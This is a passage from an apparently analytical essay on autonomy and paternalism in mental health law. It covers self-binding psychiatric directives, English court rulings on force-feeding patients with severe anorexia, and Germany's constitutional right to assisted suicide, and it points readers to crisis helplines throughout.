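| Thinking is still valid when unwell | 2% | 14% | 40% |
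| Practical benefits, such as getting treatment | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Benefits to autonomy, rights or empowerment | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| Practical harms, such as unsuitable treatment | 2% | 22% | 9% |
| Harms to autonomy, rights or self-respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Problems with writing or applying the directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |

Supporters and opponents often both appealed to autonomy. A supporter who already used such an arrangement wrote, "It gives back the power to me." An opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Others worried that they would change their minds while well and forget to update the plan. Eight supporters hoped that a directive would reduce their risk of suicide, and one explained that they wanted to die only when depressed.

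About a third of the 565 people had been detained under mental health law (36 percent of supporters and 25 percent of opponents), so many of them knew what compulsory treatment was like. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that people favour these directives only because they have never experienced force.

The percentages are less reliable as a measure of how many people want directives like Marta's. The response rate, which includes carers, was only 5.6 percent, and most of those who explained their answers were well-educated white British women. *Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019), an earlier analysis of the same survey, found that people who trusted mental health services tended to be more interested in self-binding, and people without that trust may have been less likely to take part.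 The wording of the question also favoured a yes answer.

A more basic problem is that the question did not mention force or admission to hospital. People can also use an advance care plan to request treatment at home. One opponent evidently read the question this way, and objected that someone who had planned to stay at home might turn out to need hospital. Many supporters clearly had compulsory treatment in mind, but the 77 percent figure does not measure how many asked for it.

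Most people presumably also answered while they were fairly well. The survey is therefore mainly evidence of what Marta would say when she signs, which we already know from her directive.

The answers are a stronger challenge to the United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which wants to abolish both involuntary treatment and the assessment of mental capacity. The committee also says that all disabled people have a right to plan in advance, but Gergel and colleagues argue that its position seems to remove the basis for such planning. If nobody may ever find that Marta lacks capacity, it is hard to explain why her latest refusal should not cancel her earlier requests.

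### Refusing while capacity remains

Most supporters described a definite change in their thinking when they became severely ill, and few people in any group worried that staff might act before a person had lost capacity. Gergel and colleagues think these findings help to answer that worry, which has been the main obstacle to introducing the directives. But people were mostly describing severe episodes, whereas Marta deliberately chose early signs, and after four bad nights she may still be able to decide. One ambivalent person said they had at times been unwell but still "perfectly able" to make decisions.

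Much of the reason for having a directive is to allow others to act early. By the time Marta has clearly lost capacity, her savings may be gone, and the hospital could often treat her without a directive. Some writers therefore propose following the directive whether or not she has capacity, which Gergel and colleagues call the most controversial option. Others would act when the risk is high enough, or would treat capacity as a matter of degree. Gergel and colleagues take their survey of these proposals from *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015).

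Suppose a man agrees on Monday to a knee operation and tells the surgeon to ignore any later change of mind. On Tuesday he calls it off. If he is thinking clearly, the surgeon must not operate. Marta's case differs because she knows from experience that her illness makes her refuse treatment. But if she has capacity today, she can take that experience into account, and her refusal has no defect that would let her earlier choice override it. Staff who treat her anyway because they fear for her savings come very close to hard paternalism, even though she signed a request for treatment in advance.

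The directive can still help while her capacity is in doubt. Marta picked the warning signs herself after two episodes, so they are a better reason to question her capacity than a stranger's suspicion. Feinberg's test would allow the staff to keep her briefly while they find out whether she has capacity. She could also have written that any withdrawal takes effect only after two days. That would bind her for two days even if she had capacity, but the restriction is small and she would have chosen it knowingly. Two more nights without sleep might also make her condition much clearer.

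### The Dutch provisions

The Netherlands is one of the very few countries whose law provides explicitly for self-binding directives. It has done so since 2008, and the rules now stand in the *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018), the Dutch law on compulsory mental health care, which took effect in 2020. Anyone aged sixteen or over who has capacity can write a directive together with the professional responsible for their care. It must describe:

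- the circumstances in which staff must give compulsory care to prevent serious harm;
- what care they may give, and for how long at most;
- when the compulsory care must end;
- how long the directive remains valid;
- which relatives or friends to contact.

An independent doctor or another approved expert must state whether the person has capacity, and the person, the professional and the institution's medical director must all sign the directive. The same rules apply to withdrawing a directive, so Marta could not withdraw hers just by tearing it up.

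Even with a directive, a judge has to authorize forced treatment, and the usual conditions for compulsory care still apply, including that there is no voluntary alternative and that the care is proportionate and likely to work. Serious financial harm to the patient herself can count as the harm to be prevented. But staff must also honour the wishes of a patient who can reasonably judge her own interests, unless her life is in acute danger or other people face a serious risk. The threat to Marta's savings may therefore be enough to justify treating her if she has lost capacity, but not if she still has it, regardless of what she signed. When her life is in acute danger, staff may legally override even a refusal made with capacity, which is hard paternalism unless her earlier consent still counts.

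In *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, Nauta and Meynen (2025) point out that the law names restoring a patient's autonomy as one purpose of compulsory care. They find this idea valuable, but report that the law has not reduced coercion and has created a lot of paperwork. The paperwork has hindered directives too. A comparison of three European countries, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that legal authorization can take more than four weeks, by which time Marta could have lost everything she wanted to protect. Van Melle and colleagues found that very few people complete a directive.

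An official evaluation in 2022 concluded that the law was not yet achieving its aims, according to *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, the explanatory memorandum to a draft bill on which the government consulted the public in 2025. The memorandum's article-by-article part, *Memorie van toelichting*, explains that a judge would have to rule on a directive within three working days of receiving the prosecutor's request. Staff could begin treatment as soon as the prosecutor filed the request, but could give only the kinds of care that the patient had listed. If she refused treatment while lacking capacity, staff would normally follow the directive. She could withdraw it only while she had capacity.

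These changes would make Marta's directive much more useful, but they would also let staff use force before a judge had heard her. The memorandum's defence is that she shaped the request herself, which is fair if the directive still reflects what she wants. But the bill would not require anyone to update an old directive before using it, because its drafters feared the delay. They would rely on her having revised it while she was well, and several people in the British survey doubted they would remember to do that.

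No published trial, even from 2025 or 2026, seems to compare people who have such directives with people who don't. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews the reasons for and against them in 50 articles, and King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self binding directives* reports that the researchers want pilot projects with independent review and careful assessment of capacity. Anyone running a trial would have to decide what counts as success. Researchers often judge advance planning by whether it keeps people out of hospital, but Marta asked to be admitted, so by that measure her directive would fail every time the staff followed it.

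## Force-feeding in severe anorexia: how courts have weighed it

In 2012, a judge in the Court of Protection had to decide whether doctors could force-feed a 32-year-old woman known as E. The court makes decisions for people in England and Wales who lack the capacity to make their own. 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v E & Others* (2012) describes E as intelligent and articulate. She had studied to be a doctor. She had severe anorexia nervosa, a personality disorder, and a dependence on alcohol and opiates. Doctors had detained her under mental health law about ten times in six years.

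E's parents and doctors had concluded that nothing more would help, and she had been receiving only end-of-life care for five weeks when the local authority took the case to court. E did not seek death, but she saw her life as pointless and wanted to be free to refuse food. Her parents asked the judge to let her have "some control over what would be the last phase of her life".

Anyone with an eating disorder can ask a doctor for help. They can also call 988 in the United States and Canada, or 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, at any hour.

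### Why E's refusals did not bind her doctors

The judge, Peter Jackson, accepted that E could understand and remember what the doctors told her, and could communicate a decision. But he found that she could not weigh the information, because the need to keep calories out of her body had become "the card that trumps all others". Strong sedatives and physical weakness made this worse. He admitted that such a patient is in a catch-22, since her decision not to eat proves that she cannot decide.

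E had tried to prevent this by signing two advance refusals of treatment in 2011, the second with legal advice and in front of an independent advocate. Like Marta, who was asking for treatment rather than refusing it, she wrote that nothing she did later should count as a change of mind. Jackson agreed that the second document met the legal formalities and that most doctors at the time had thought she had capacity. But nobody had formally assessed her, and doctors detained her for treatment within a day of her signing. He held that such a grave decision needed "a full, reasoned and contemporaneous assessment", and he doubted that one would have found that she had capacity.

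Kong (2014), in *Beyond the Balancing Scales*, finds this deeply troubling. E had reluctantly accepted tube feeding for months, and gained weight, so that people would recognise her next refusal as valid. That took planning and the ability to put a distant goal ahead of an immediate fear. Jackson could reply that E's goal was to regain the power to refuse food, so the plan may have served the compulsion. But the plan still suggests her fear did not always trump everything else. The law also presumes capacity, and it seems unfair to hold a missing assessment against the patient when professionals failed to carry one out.

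### Two lists and a narrow result

Because E had not validly refused treatment, Jackson had to decide what was in her best interests. The treatment would mean a year or more of tube feeding, under restraint or sedation whenever she resisted. E had told a doctor that earlier feeding felt like reliving the sexual abuse she had suffered as a child. Her chance of recovery was about 20 percent, and her chance of surviving the treatment was no better than even.

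Against feeding her by force, the judge listed that leaving her alone would:

- reflect her wishes and respect her autonomy;
- spare her the risks and the harrowing aspects of treatment;
- let her die with dignity and close to home.

He added that treatment had limited prospects of success, and that her parents and doctors were at best sceptical. In favour of treatment, E would die without it and lose the chance to recover and lead a fairly normal life, and some medical opinion held that she was treatable. There are more reasons against treatment than for it, but the count means little because several of those against overlap and one of those for it is that she would otherwise die.

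Jackson found the two sides "almost exactly in equilibrium", but thought the balance tipped "slowly but unmistakably" towards treatment. He explained that there is a strong legal presumption in favour of preserving life and that nothing in E's case displaced it. BioEdge quotes his remark that E did not see her life as valuable now, "but she may in future".

According to the table of cases in Butler-Cole, Wenban-Smith and Kohn (2024), *Anorexia*, he said that he would not have overruled E if treatment had been futile, and that he relied on a promise of services and funding she had never had before. The state was now "honour-bound" to provide them in the short, medium and long term. This resembles a moral remainder, since overruling E created an obligation to her, but the authorities had to accept that obligation in advance, as a condition of overruling her.

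### When judges refused to allow force

A few months later, another judge, Eleanor King, reached the opposite decision about Ms L, who was 29 and had spent most of her life since the age of 14 in hospital. L's organs were failing, the sedation needed to feed her by force would very probably have killed her, and her prospects of recovery "approach[ed] zero". King allowed nutrition only with L's agreement, though she permitted minimal force to give L sugar in an emergency.

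Jackson himself refused to order force-feeding in 2016 for Miss W, who had been ill for 20 years and had spent about ten of them in hospital units. No doctor was willing to feed her under sedation, so he approved her discharge with support at home as "the least worst option". In June 2025, as Mental Health Law Online's *Case (Non-forcible treatment of anorexia)* reports, a judge agreed that doctors could stop using force or the threat of it to feed FF, a detained patient, because feeding her this way was futile as a treatment for her anorexia and highly burdensome.

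### Patricia, 2023 and 2025

A woman known as Patricia had been ill with anorexia since she was about ten, and also has autism and a strong tendency to resist demands. In May 2023, three doctors urged Mr Justice Moor to approve tube feeding under restraint. An independent expert thought this was unlikely to work, but said he would do it rather than let a patient of his own die. Patricia called the treatment torture. She promised to eat more, which she began doing within days.

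Moor found reason to believe that she lacked capacity to decide about treatment, but he still refused to approve force. He thought that force would cause enormous distress "to achieve very little" and that any lasting improvement had to come from her. In October, he extended the order to every hospital admission and to any treatment she did not want, recognising that she might well die as a result.

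By 2025, Patricia was much more ill. Specialist units had turned her away, some citing the order, and a treatment plan she had helped design had collapsed after eight days. Her parents and aunt asked the court to reconsider. She fiercely opposed them, writing that "Taking away my autonomy will NEVER work". But she also told her aunt that she did not want to die, and that she wanted to walk up mountains and swim in the sea.

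In *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia* (2025), Mrs Justice Arbuthnot lifted the 2023 orders. She left the choice of treatment to the doctors and did not order force-feeding. Doughty Street Chambers' *Court of Protection removes barriers for anorexic woman to receive life-saving treatment* (2025) calls this the first eating disorder case in which the court reversed an order that had prevented such treatment.

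Arbuthnot said that Moor's decisions had been right when he made them, but on her account the circumstances had since changed. Patricia was closer to death, and there was no longer any hope that she would gain weight by herself. The orders had also put an "impossible burden" on Patricia by making her survival depend on agreeing to something her illness prevented her from accepting.

This explains much of the reversal. But Moor had already foreseen that Patricia would probably die, and the doctors who knew her best still doubted that force would work. Arbuthnot also valued Patricia's refusal differently, agreeing with the family's lawyer that by respecting her autonomy, the court had let her anorexia "call the shots". That view would have applied in 2023 too. The judges also faced different questions. Moor had to decide whether to approve force, while Arbuthnot had to decide whether to keep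 ruling it out, and someone could reasonably decline to do either.

### Whose values are they?

A psychiatrist who gave evidence for Patricia's family said that a fear of gaining weight drove her priorities and did not come from her authentic self. Marta's episodes of mania came between long periods of good health, so one can at least ask what she values when she is well. But Arbuthnot found that Patricia had never had values "which were not enmeshed" with her anorexia, so the court had no values from a healthy adulthood to consult.

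Patricia also wants to live, walk and travel, and refusing food defeats all of these aims. Cholbi's theory might permit interference because distorted reasoning is frustrating them. But the theory also requires that force be likely to achieve her aims, and that would still have to be shown.

E is harder to fit into this account because she had largely stopped believing that life had anything to offer her. According to an article in The Conversation, the problem was her values rather than her reasoning, because she valued not eating above everything else, including her life. If so, the judge overruled a value that most people find baffling and called this a finding about her ability to weigh information.

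In the 2020 case of AB, a 28-year-old woman, Mrs Justice Roberts said that AB was entitled to bring her own "values or outlook" to the decision, but that her illness had produced an "overvalued idea" which overwhelmed her thinking. This distinction makes sense because, although a religious belief like a Jehovah's Witness's can also matter more to someone than staying alive, it usually fits with the rest of what the believer cares about, whereas a patient may feel that her fear of food wrecks everything else she cares about.

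It is less clear how a patient with severe anorexia could ever show that she has capacity. Roberts found that AB lacked it even though she did not give weight gain as her reason for refusing treatment. Kong objects that E would have had to reason in a "non-anorexic" way to pass, which makes the diagnosis itself the test. The Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) defends the courts' approach, arguing that people with severe, active anorexia almost always lack capacity to decide about nutrition but may decide well about money, relationships and medication.

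Courts do distinguish between kinds of decisions when they assess capacity. In 2014, a judge found that Ms X could not decide about treatment for her anorexia, though her doctors thought she could decide about her alcohol use. Judges therefore don't treat anorexia as removing all capacity, but Kong's complaint still seems largely right for decisions about food, which are the ones in dispute.

### What a finding of incapacity changes

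If E had had capacity, her refusal would have been binding unless doctors used mental health law, and the Court of Protection could not have weighed it against her life. Once Jackson found that she lacked capacity, her wishes became one consideration among several, though still the first on his list. The conflict between autonomy and harm remained, but it now arose after the capacity decision, and Jackson rather than E had to resolve it. A great deal therefore depends on a borderline judgement about how well a person can weigh information.

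A judge can reduce the effect by giving the person's wishes very great weight, as Moor did. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When does a Court of Protection order do more harm than good?* suggests that when those wishes are "so profoundly ambivalent", a judge who hands the decision back may be abdicating responsibility. Patricia wanted to live but did not want the food that would keep her alive. The judge had to choose which wish to follow, and calling the result respect for her autonomy hid that choice.

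Since September 2025, doctors have detained Patricia under the Mental Health Act 1983. From 1 July 2026, they fed her entirely by tube, with restraint and sedation, although she was willing to eat and drink. She asked the Court of Protection to declare that this was against her best interests, and said the hospital was offering a false choice between forced feeding and no feeding. The hospital replied that it could not treat her without this regime and that stopping it would put her life at risk.

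On 23 July, Mr Justice Peel (2026) dismissed Patricia's application in *Re Patricia MHA 1983 and s28 MCA 2005*. He held that the court has no power to make a best-interests decision about treatment for mental disorder that doctors are giving under the 1983 Act's compulsory powers. Patricia could still ask for judicial review or bring a human rights claim. He did not decide whether the feeding was right. But under the ruling, the clinician in charge is now the first to do the weighing that Jackson and Moor did in open court, and may override her objection whether or not she has capacity.

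### Incomparable, uncertain or weighed differently?

Jackson's "almost exactly in equilibrium" and Arbuthnot's "nearly equal" might suggest that life and self-determination are incomparable. Kong thinks nobody can objectively measure one against the other. The whipped cream test gives this view some support. If the options for E had been exactly equal, raising her chance of recovery from 20 to 21 percent should have settled the matter, but it is hard to believe that her parents would have changed their minds.

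But both judges did compare life with self-determination, and in some cases the comparison is easy. If E had had a 95 percent chance of recovery after a week of mild discomfort, hardly anyone would have let her die. When L had almost no chance of recovery, King did not find the decision close. The two values can therefore be compared at the extremes, and at most some cases in between are incomparable.

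Uncertainty about the facts explains more of the pattern. Jackson allowed force-feeding for E, who had some prospect of recovery, but not for W, whose doctors could offer none, and his values were presumably the same in both cases. Experts also disagreed widely about Patricia. In 2023, the independent expert put the chance that force-feeding would bring significant and lasting improvement at under 5 percent, while the family's psychiatrist later cited research in which 70 percent of patients did well. Two judges with the same values could disagree about feeding her if they believed different experts.

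Yet better forecasts would not have settled every case. E's parents knew that she had some chance of recovery but thought it did not justify another year of force. Kong contrasts Jackson's emphasis on life in E's case with King's approach in L's. King wrote that she would "instinctively pull back" from filling what might be L's last conscious moments with fear. Reasonable judges may weigh the same values differently, but this contrast does not prove it, because the two judges decided different cases. The best evidence for it is probably Moor's refusal to follow three doctors who wanted to save Patricia's life, though he also doubted that their plan would work.

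### Weighing without a scale

Jackson called the balancing exercise "not mechanistic but intuitive". A critic can say that this makes it arbitrary. Kong imagines a judge who gives life 100 units before the weighing starts. Someone could object that it should be 70, but weighing can't show which number is right. Kong concludes that the important moral reasoning happens before the weighing.

In 2000, Lord Justice Thorpe told judges to list the gains and losses of a proposed treatment, estimate how likely each was, and approve it only if the account was "in relatively significant credit". In E's case, the gains and losses were almost even. The presumption in favour of life was decisive, because it meant that the case for letting her refuse had to be clearly stronger. If the court had instead presumed against using force on an unwilling patient, the same gains and losses would have led to the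 opposite order.

The presumption is public and long established, so Jackson did not invent it for E. One can defend it on the grounds that death is irreversible, but this defence is weaker than usual here because the treatment itself might have killed her.

Intuitive weighing can be more disciplined than simply following one's feelings. Jackson said which facts would have changed his mind, so he could be held to them, and he decided the other way when he met a patient whom no treatment seemed able to help. But this discipline works only if people can compare cases, and in AB's case Roberts said that the outcomes of similar cases must not influence her. Treating each patient as an individual is a good reason not to copy an earlier result, but it does not justify leaving the difference unexplained, particularly to a patient who has learned that another judge let someone much like her refuse.

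## Germany's right to a self-determined death

Peter Jackson could weigh E's life against her wishes only because he had found that she could not decide about treatment for herself. In 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) ruled on people who can decide for themselves, holding that a person who freely decides to end their own life has a constitutional right to do so and to accept help from anyone willing to give it. The court also held that the state must protect people whose decision is not free, and heard expert evidence that a wish to die is usually temporary.

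Anyone thinking about suicide can talk to someone at any hour by calling 116 123 in Germany, the United Kingdom and Ireland, or 988 in the United States and Canada.

### The law that the court struck down

German law does not punish suicide, and before 2015 it did not punish helping someone who had freely decided on it. In December 2015, a new section of the Criminal Code, § 217, made it a crime to provide or arrange an opportunity for suicide as a "professionalised service", with a penalty of up to three years in prison. The term covered anyone who intended to help repeatedly, even without pay, so doctors and non-profit associations risked prosecution.

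According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 26 February 2020* (2020), parliament worried that such services might make assisted suicide seem normal, so that old and ill people would feel they ought to use them. It also worried that a provider who wanted clients to go through with it might sway someone who had not firmly decided. Seriously ill people, associations, doctors and lawyers challenged the law.

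A German law that restricts this kind of right must have a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, be necessary for it, and not burden people out of proportion to the good it does. The court accepted the aim and agreed that a criminal ban could help. It left open whether the ban was necessary, because nobody knew how well milder measures would work. But it found the burden far too great. Few doctors would help, and professional rules in much of Germany prohibited them from doing so. Neither palliative care nor help abroad made up for this, because patients may decline palliative care and the state cannot send people abroad to exercise their rights. The ban therefore left almost no real way to use the right, and it placed every decision under an "irrefutable blanket suspicion of lacking freedom and reflection".

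### A right that does not depend on illness

The court derived the right from two guarantees in the German constitution, human dignity and the free development of one's personality. It could have limited the right to people who are dying. One bill that parliament considered in 2015 would have let doctors help only patients with an irreversible and probably terminal condition.

The court refused to limit the right to certain causes. Doing so would require the state to judge a person's motives, which the court thought incompatible with a free person's right to set their own standards. It also expected that deciding which cases qualified would be very difficult. The right therefore applies "in all stages of life", and a free decision "does not require any explanation or justification".

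The court restricted what the state may judge, but it did not find that all reasons for dying are equally good or that other people must agree with them. A woman who thinks her brother is wrong about his future may still tell him so for as long as he will listen, as Mill would have allowed. The court also held that no one can ever be obliged to assist in a suicide.

The court also rejected an argument much like Kant's, that people who end their lives forfeit their dignity by destroying the basis of their self-determination. It answered that dignity is the reason for self-determination and does not limit it. A Kantian can reject that answer and still accept the ruling, because Kant did not think others may enforce the duty to stay alive.

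### What makes a decision free

The state has to make sure that a decision to die really is the person's own. The Bundesverfassungsgericht set four conditions:

- no acute mental disorder is influencing the decision;
- the person knows everything relevant, including the alternatives and their consequences;
- nobody is putting the person under undue influence or pressure;
- the decision is "lasting" to some degree and has "a certain internal stability".

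Together, these conditions require more than decision-making capacity. Someone in a crisis can understand and weigh information but still fail the last condition, because their wish to die may pass within days. The conditions are close to what Feinberg meant by a "voluntary enough" choice.

Experts told the court that people often take back a wish to die once they learn what other options they have. The court also cited data showing that 80 to 90 percent of people who survive an unpremeditated suicide attempt later consider it a mistake. That share is much higher than in the Philadelphia study, perhaps because those patients answered within days and not all of them had acted on impulse.

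The experts also estimated that about 90 percent of people who die by suicide have a mental health condition, but that depression limits the capacity to consent in only about 20 to 25 percent. If both estimates are right, a diagnosis alone is not enough, and how each person is deciding has to be examined. The remaining decisions were not necessarily free in the court's sense, because many of these people may have lacked information about help or had a wish to die that would have passed.

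### Social pressure

Pressure can undermine a decision even when nobody makes a threat. Suppose an 84-year-old woman lives in a care home, and her children mention the fees whenever they visit. They love her and would be horrified if she took this as a reason to die. But if assisted suicide had become normal for people her age, she might start to feel that she had to justify staying alive.

The court held that a person must never have to explain why she goes on living. The constitution protects her life as a value that needs no justification, so the state may, and must, counteract expectations that she justify it. It may also take precautions so that people in difficult stages of life do not have to take a position on assisted suicide services.

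The court admitted that the evidence for this danger was thin. Experts told it that some elderly people near the Dutch border had moved to German homes because Dutch ones openly offered assisted dying. They also described rules in Oregon under which patients could be reimbursed for assisted suicide but might not have certain treatments for a terminal illness paid for. The Dutch example shows that people were afraid, which matters in itself, but it doesn't show that anyone died because of pressure. The number of assisted deaths has risen in several countries that allow them, but the court noted that greater public acceptance could explain the rise as well as pressure could.

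The court still allowed parliament to act on a plausible risk, but the aim must be to ensure that people decide freely. Parliament may not aim simply to keep the number of assisted suicides low, or restrict them because most people disapprove.

### Checking a choice or overriding it?

The court left parliament many ways to protect free decisions. Parliament may require counselling and waiting periods, license the organisations that offer help, prohibit especially dangerous forms of assistance, and punish those who break the rules. It may require different evidence of a serious and lasting decision depending on the circumstances. But it may not make a diagnosis of incurable or terminal illness a condition of assistance.

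Most of these measures check whether the person is deciding autonomously. If a counsellor discovers that a man wants to die because he wrongly believes his illness is untreatable, correcting him doesn't override his autonomy. Even a waiting period can be a check, since only time can show whether a decision lasts. The two-week wait for a loan is different, because the careful borrower's choice was already sound on the first day.

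However, someone may have held the same view for years before first asking for help. Making that person wait longer restricts a free choice, mainly to protect other people whose wish to die would pass. The court permits this as long as a real way to exercise the right remains. So although it ranks autonomy extremely high, it accepts that one person's free choice may have to wait in order to protect the free choice of others.

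Harm also affects how strict the check is. The court requires "a certain internal stability" because death is irreversible and life is one of the highest values in the constitution. Nobody has to show such stability before resigning from a job. The risk-related standard of capacity works in much the same way. But once a person has met the court's standard, the German state can no longer treat the harm of death as a reason to obstruct them. In E's case, by contrast, the judge weighed the presumption in favour of life throughout.

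None of this supports leaving a person alone in a crisis. The judges ruled on a ban on assisting suicide, not on emergency rescue. A stranger who finds someone about to end their life has no evidence that any of the four conditions is met, and the court requires the state to discourage suicides that are not freely chosen.

### From the failed bills to late 2026

On 6 July 2023, the German Bundestag held free votes on two bills to regulate assisted suicide. Lars Castellucci, a Social Democrat, spoke for a group that wanted to allow assistance without encouraging it. Their bill would have made assisted suicide a crime again, with exceptions. It failed by 304 votes to 363, according to DW, though other counts differ by a vote or two.

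The rival bill, from groups around Katrin Helling-Plahr and Renate Künast, would have kept repeated assistance with suicide legal. According to a plain-language summary from the Deutscher Bundestag, it would have set up counselling centres throughout Germany and required counselling before a doctor could help. Das Parlament reports that Künast argued a "broad door" to counselling would serve both self-determination and the protection of life. The bill failed by 375 votes to 286, with 20 abstentions, according to the official result, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 2* (2023).

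Without a statute, the courts have had to settle disputes. In November 2023, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the state did not have to help seriously ill people end their lives when they asked it to, because they could realistically turn to willing doctors. In February 2024, a court in Essen sentenced a doctor to three years in prison for assisting the suicide of a man whose severe mental illness had prevented him from deciding freely. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the conviction in 2025. Anyone who assists a suicide therefore has to judge correctly whether the person's decision is free, but there is no legal procedure for assessing this.

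The criminal law professor Anette Grünewald warned that this legal risk could leave hardly any doctors willing to help. In September 2026, the Deutscher Juristentag, a conference of German lawyers whose votes do not bind parliament, largely adopted her proposals. beck-aktuell's *Regulierung der Sterbehilfe* (2026) reports that its criminal law section voted for documented medical counselling, information and assessment, with psychiatric expertise whenever someone is in an acute crisis. The section also voted for licences for organisations and fines for those who break the rules. It rejected a commission to examine each decision, and nobody supported a motion to ban the organisations.

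After years of discussion, the first professional guideline on how doctors and nurses should respond to people who say they want to die was due in October, according to Abendzeitung's *Suizidhilfe in Deutschland* (2026). A new law on assisted suicide was still outstanding in November, as Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Begleiteter Suizid* notes. Meanwhile, the associations choose their own standards. A press comment republished in Mittelstand Cafe's *Kommentar zur fehlenden gesetzlichen Regulierung des assistierten Suizids* (2026) calls this remarkable in a country where even opening a snack bar requires lengthy official checks.

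A law on suicide prevention has moved slowly too. The cabinet approved a bill in late 2024, but it lapsed when the parliamentary term ended early (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, *Suizidpräventionsgesetz erneut auf dem Weg*, 2026). The health ministry tried again in June 2026. Its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der nationalen Suizidprävention* (Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, 2026) cites the 10,372 suicides in Germany in 2024 as the reason for acting. The draft would create a federal office for prevention and a single national crisis number (DBfK, *Stellungnahme*, 2026). It would also oblige the German states to expand regional crisis services, according to TelefonSeelsorge Deutschland (2026), which runs a crisis line. Experts discussed the draft at a hearing in August.

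### Do the safeguards bring back a judgement about reasons?

Some defenders of the right do not want any new law on assistance. In *Viel Lärm um nichts*, Will argues that the failure of both bills was the lesser evil for people who wish to die. The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung, a humanist foundation, denies that the lack of a law has created a "dangerous gray area".

One reason for suspicion is that the court's conditions seem to allow the judgments about a person's reasons that it ruled out. A free decision requires a "realistic weighing of the pros and cons". An assessor who thinks a person's reasons are bad may conclude that the weighing was unrealistic, and so refuse help because of those reasons while claiming to test only whether the decision is free. Doctors applying Tarasenko-Struc's rationality condition face the same temptation.

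The objection is much weaker when a counsellor corrects a factual belief. Suppose a man tells her that he wants to die because he will never be free of his debts. She can explain how insolvency works and arrange for him to see a debt adviser that week. She is judging his false belief about the debts, not his values. But if he accepts all this and says that life still means nothing to him, she cannot correct him in the same way. She can look for depression, invite him back and tell him what she thinks he is missing. If she reports that his decision is unfree simply because she disagrees with it, she is making the judgement the court prohibited.

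Counselling therefore fits the ruling better than a panel that approves or rejects applications, because a counsellor can do most of her work without judging the decision. But somebody still has to judge whether an illness is distorting it. A right of appeal and a requirement that assessors explain their conclusions would make it easier to notice when an assessor has called a decision unfree only because the reasons for it seemed bad.

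Canada allows assisted death only for people with a grievous and irremediable medical condition. When Parliament widened access in 2021, it excluded people whose only condition was a mental illness, at first until March 2023. It later extended the exclusion to March 2024 and then, in February 2024, to 17 March 2027, when it will end unless Parliament legislates again. Ministers said that the health system was not ready, and most provinces and territories had asked for a pause. Psychiatrists also disagreed about whether anyone can tell that a mental illness will never improve, and about how to distinguish a considered request from a suicidal crisis. The German court would not let a diagnosis decide the matter either way. In Germany, a mental illness is relevant if it interferes with the person's decision, so an assessor does not have to predict that the illness is incurable but still has to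 recognise a crisis.

### Loneliness, poverty and poor care

Other critics think the court protected a freedom that many people have in law but not in practice. For example, a woman who lives alone, has lost her job and is about to lose her flat might say that she wants to die, but that she would feel differently if she could stay in her home and had someone to talk to. Nobody has threatened or deceived her, and she may not be ill.

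If the state treats poverty as pressure that makes her decision unfree, poor people lose a right that rich people keep. If it does not, it accepts as free a decision that a secure tenancy and some company might change. But the state faces this dilemma only if nobody can help her with her housing or her isolation. Stopping the eviction would not override any of her choices or require anyone to assess her reasons first. The Deutscher Pflegerat's *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Pflegerates e. V. (DPR) zum Referentenentwurf* (2026) proposes something similar, noting that university-trained community nurses can consider debt, isolation and the threat of losing a home when they organise care.

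The court held that the state must counter conditions that could lead a person to choose suicide, but may not use poor care or weak social services as a reason to abolish the right. That seems fair, since otherwise a government could restrict people's freedom by pointing to its own failures. But the ban on assistance ended with the judgment, while improving services takes money and years of work. Deutsches Ärzteblatt reports that help for people in suicidal crises is still not available everywhere and varies in quality by region.

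This is why the Bundesärztekammer, the German Medical Association, insists that prevention must take effect before any law on assisted suicide, or at the latest together with it. It fears that people in a crisis may otherwise choose assisted suicide because they see no way out, and it considers the planned funding far too low. Its demand also follows from the court's own conditions. Besides making lives worse, poor services make decisions less free, because a free decision requires knowing the alternatives, and a counsellor cannot offer the woman a crisis service that her district does not have.

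But postponing a law on assistance until the services are good enough also has a drawback, because associations are already operating and no statute obliges them to send anyone to a counsellor first. Gita Neumann argues in Humanistischer Pressedienst's *Welttag der Suizidprävention zur Verhinderung von Selbsttötungen* that responsible help with well-considered decisions must be combined with protection for people in an acute crisis who cannot decide. Compulsory counselling would at least guarantee that the woman met someone whose job was to ask about the flat.

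## Can a view that ranks autonomy first also override it?

Most people who put autonomy first still allow some interference. Feinberg accepted a short check on whether a choice is voluntary, and the German court accepted waiting periods. Gillon accepted that preventing enough harm to others could justify overriding autonomy. A critic may suspect that they all abandon that ranking as soon as a case becomes frightening.

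Soft paternalists can consistently rank autonomy first and still interfere when a choice is not the person's own, because they are not putting anything else ahead of autonomy. Other reasons for interfering are harder to reconcile with that ranking.

Anyone thinking about suicide can call 988 in the United States and Canada, or 116 123 in the United Kingdom, Ireland and Germany, at any hour.

### What strict priority rules out

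The strictest way to put autonomy first is to give it lexical priority. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, describes this as an order in which people must satisfy the first principle before moving on to the second. The name comes from dictionaries, which list "azure" before "baby" because of the first letter, whatever letters follow. Someone who gives autonomy lexical priority over welfare considers welfare only when the options are equally good for autonomy.

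Suppose a calm, well-informed hiker insists on walking under a cliff from which stones are falling, and a ranger could keep her safe by holding her sleeve for thirty seconds. If this overrides her autonomy, and autonomy has lexical priority over her welfare, the ranger may not do it, even to save her life. Lexical priority rules out weighing amounts of one value against amounts of the other, so it doesn't matter that thirty seconds is a tiny intrusion and death an enormous loss. An exception for very great losses would require that weighing, so a view that allows one may be sensible, but it doesn't give autonomy lexical priority.

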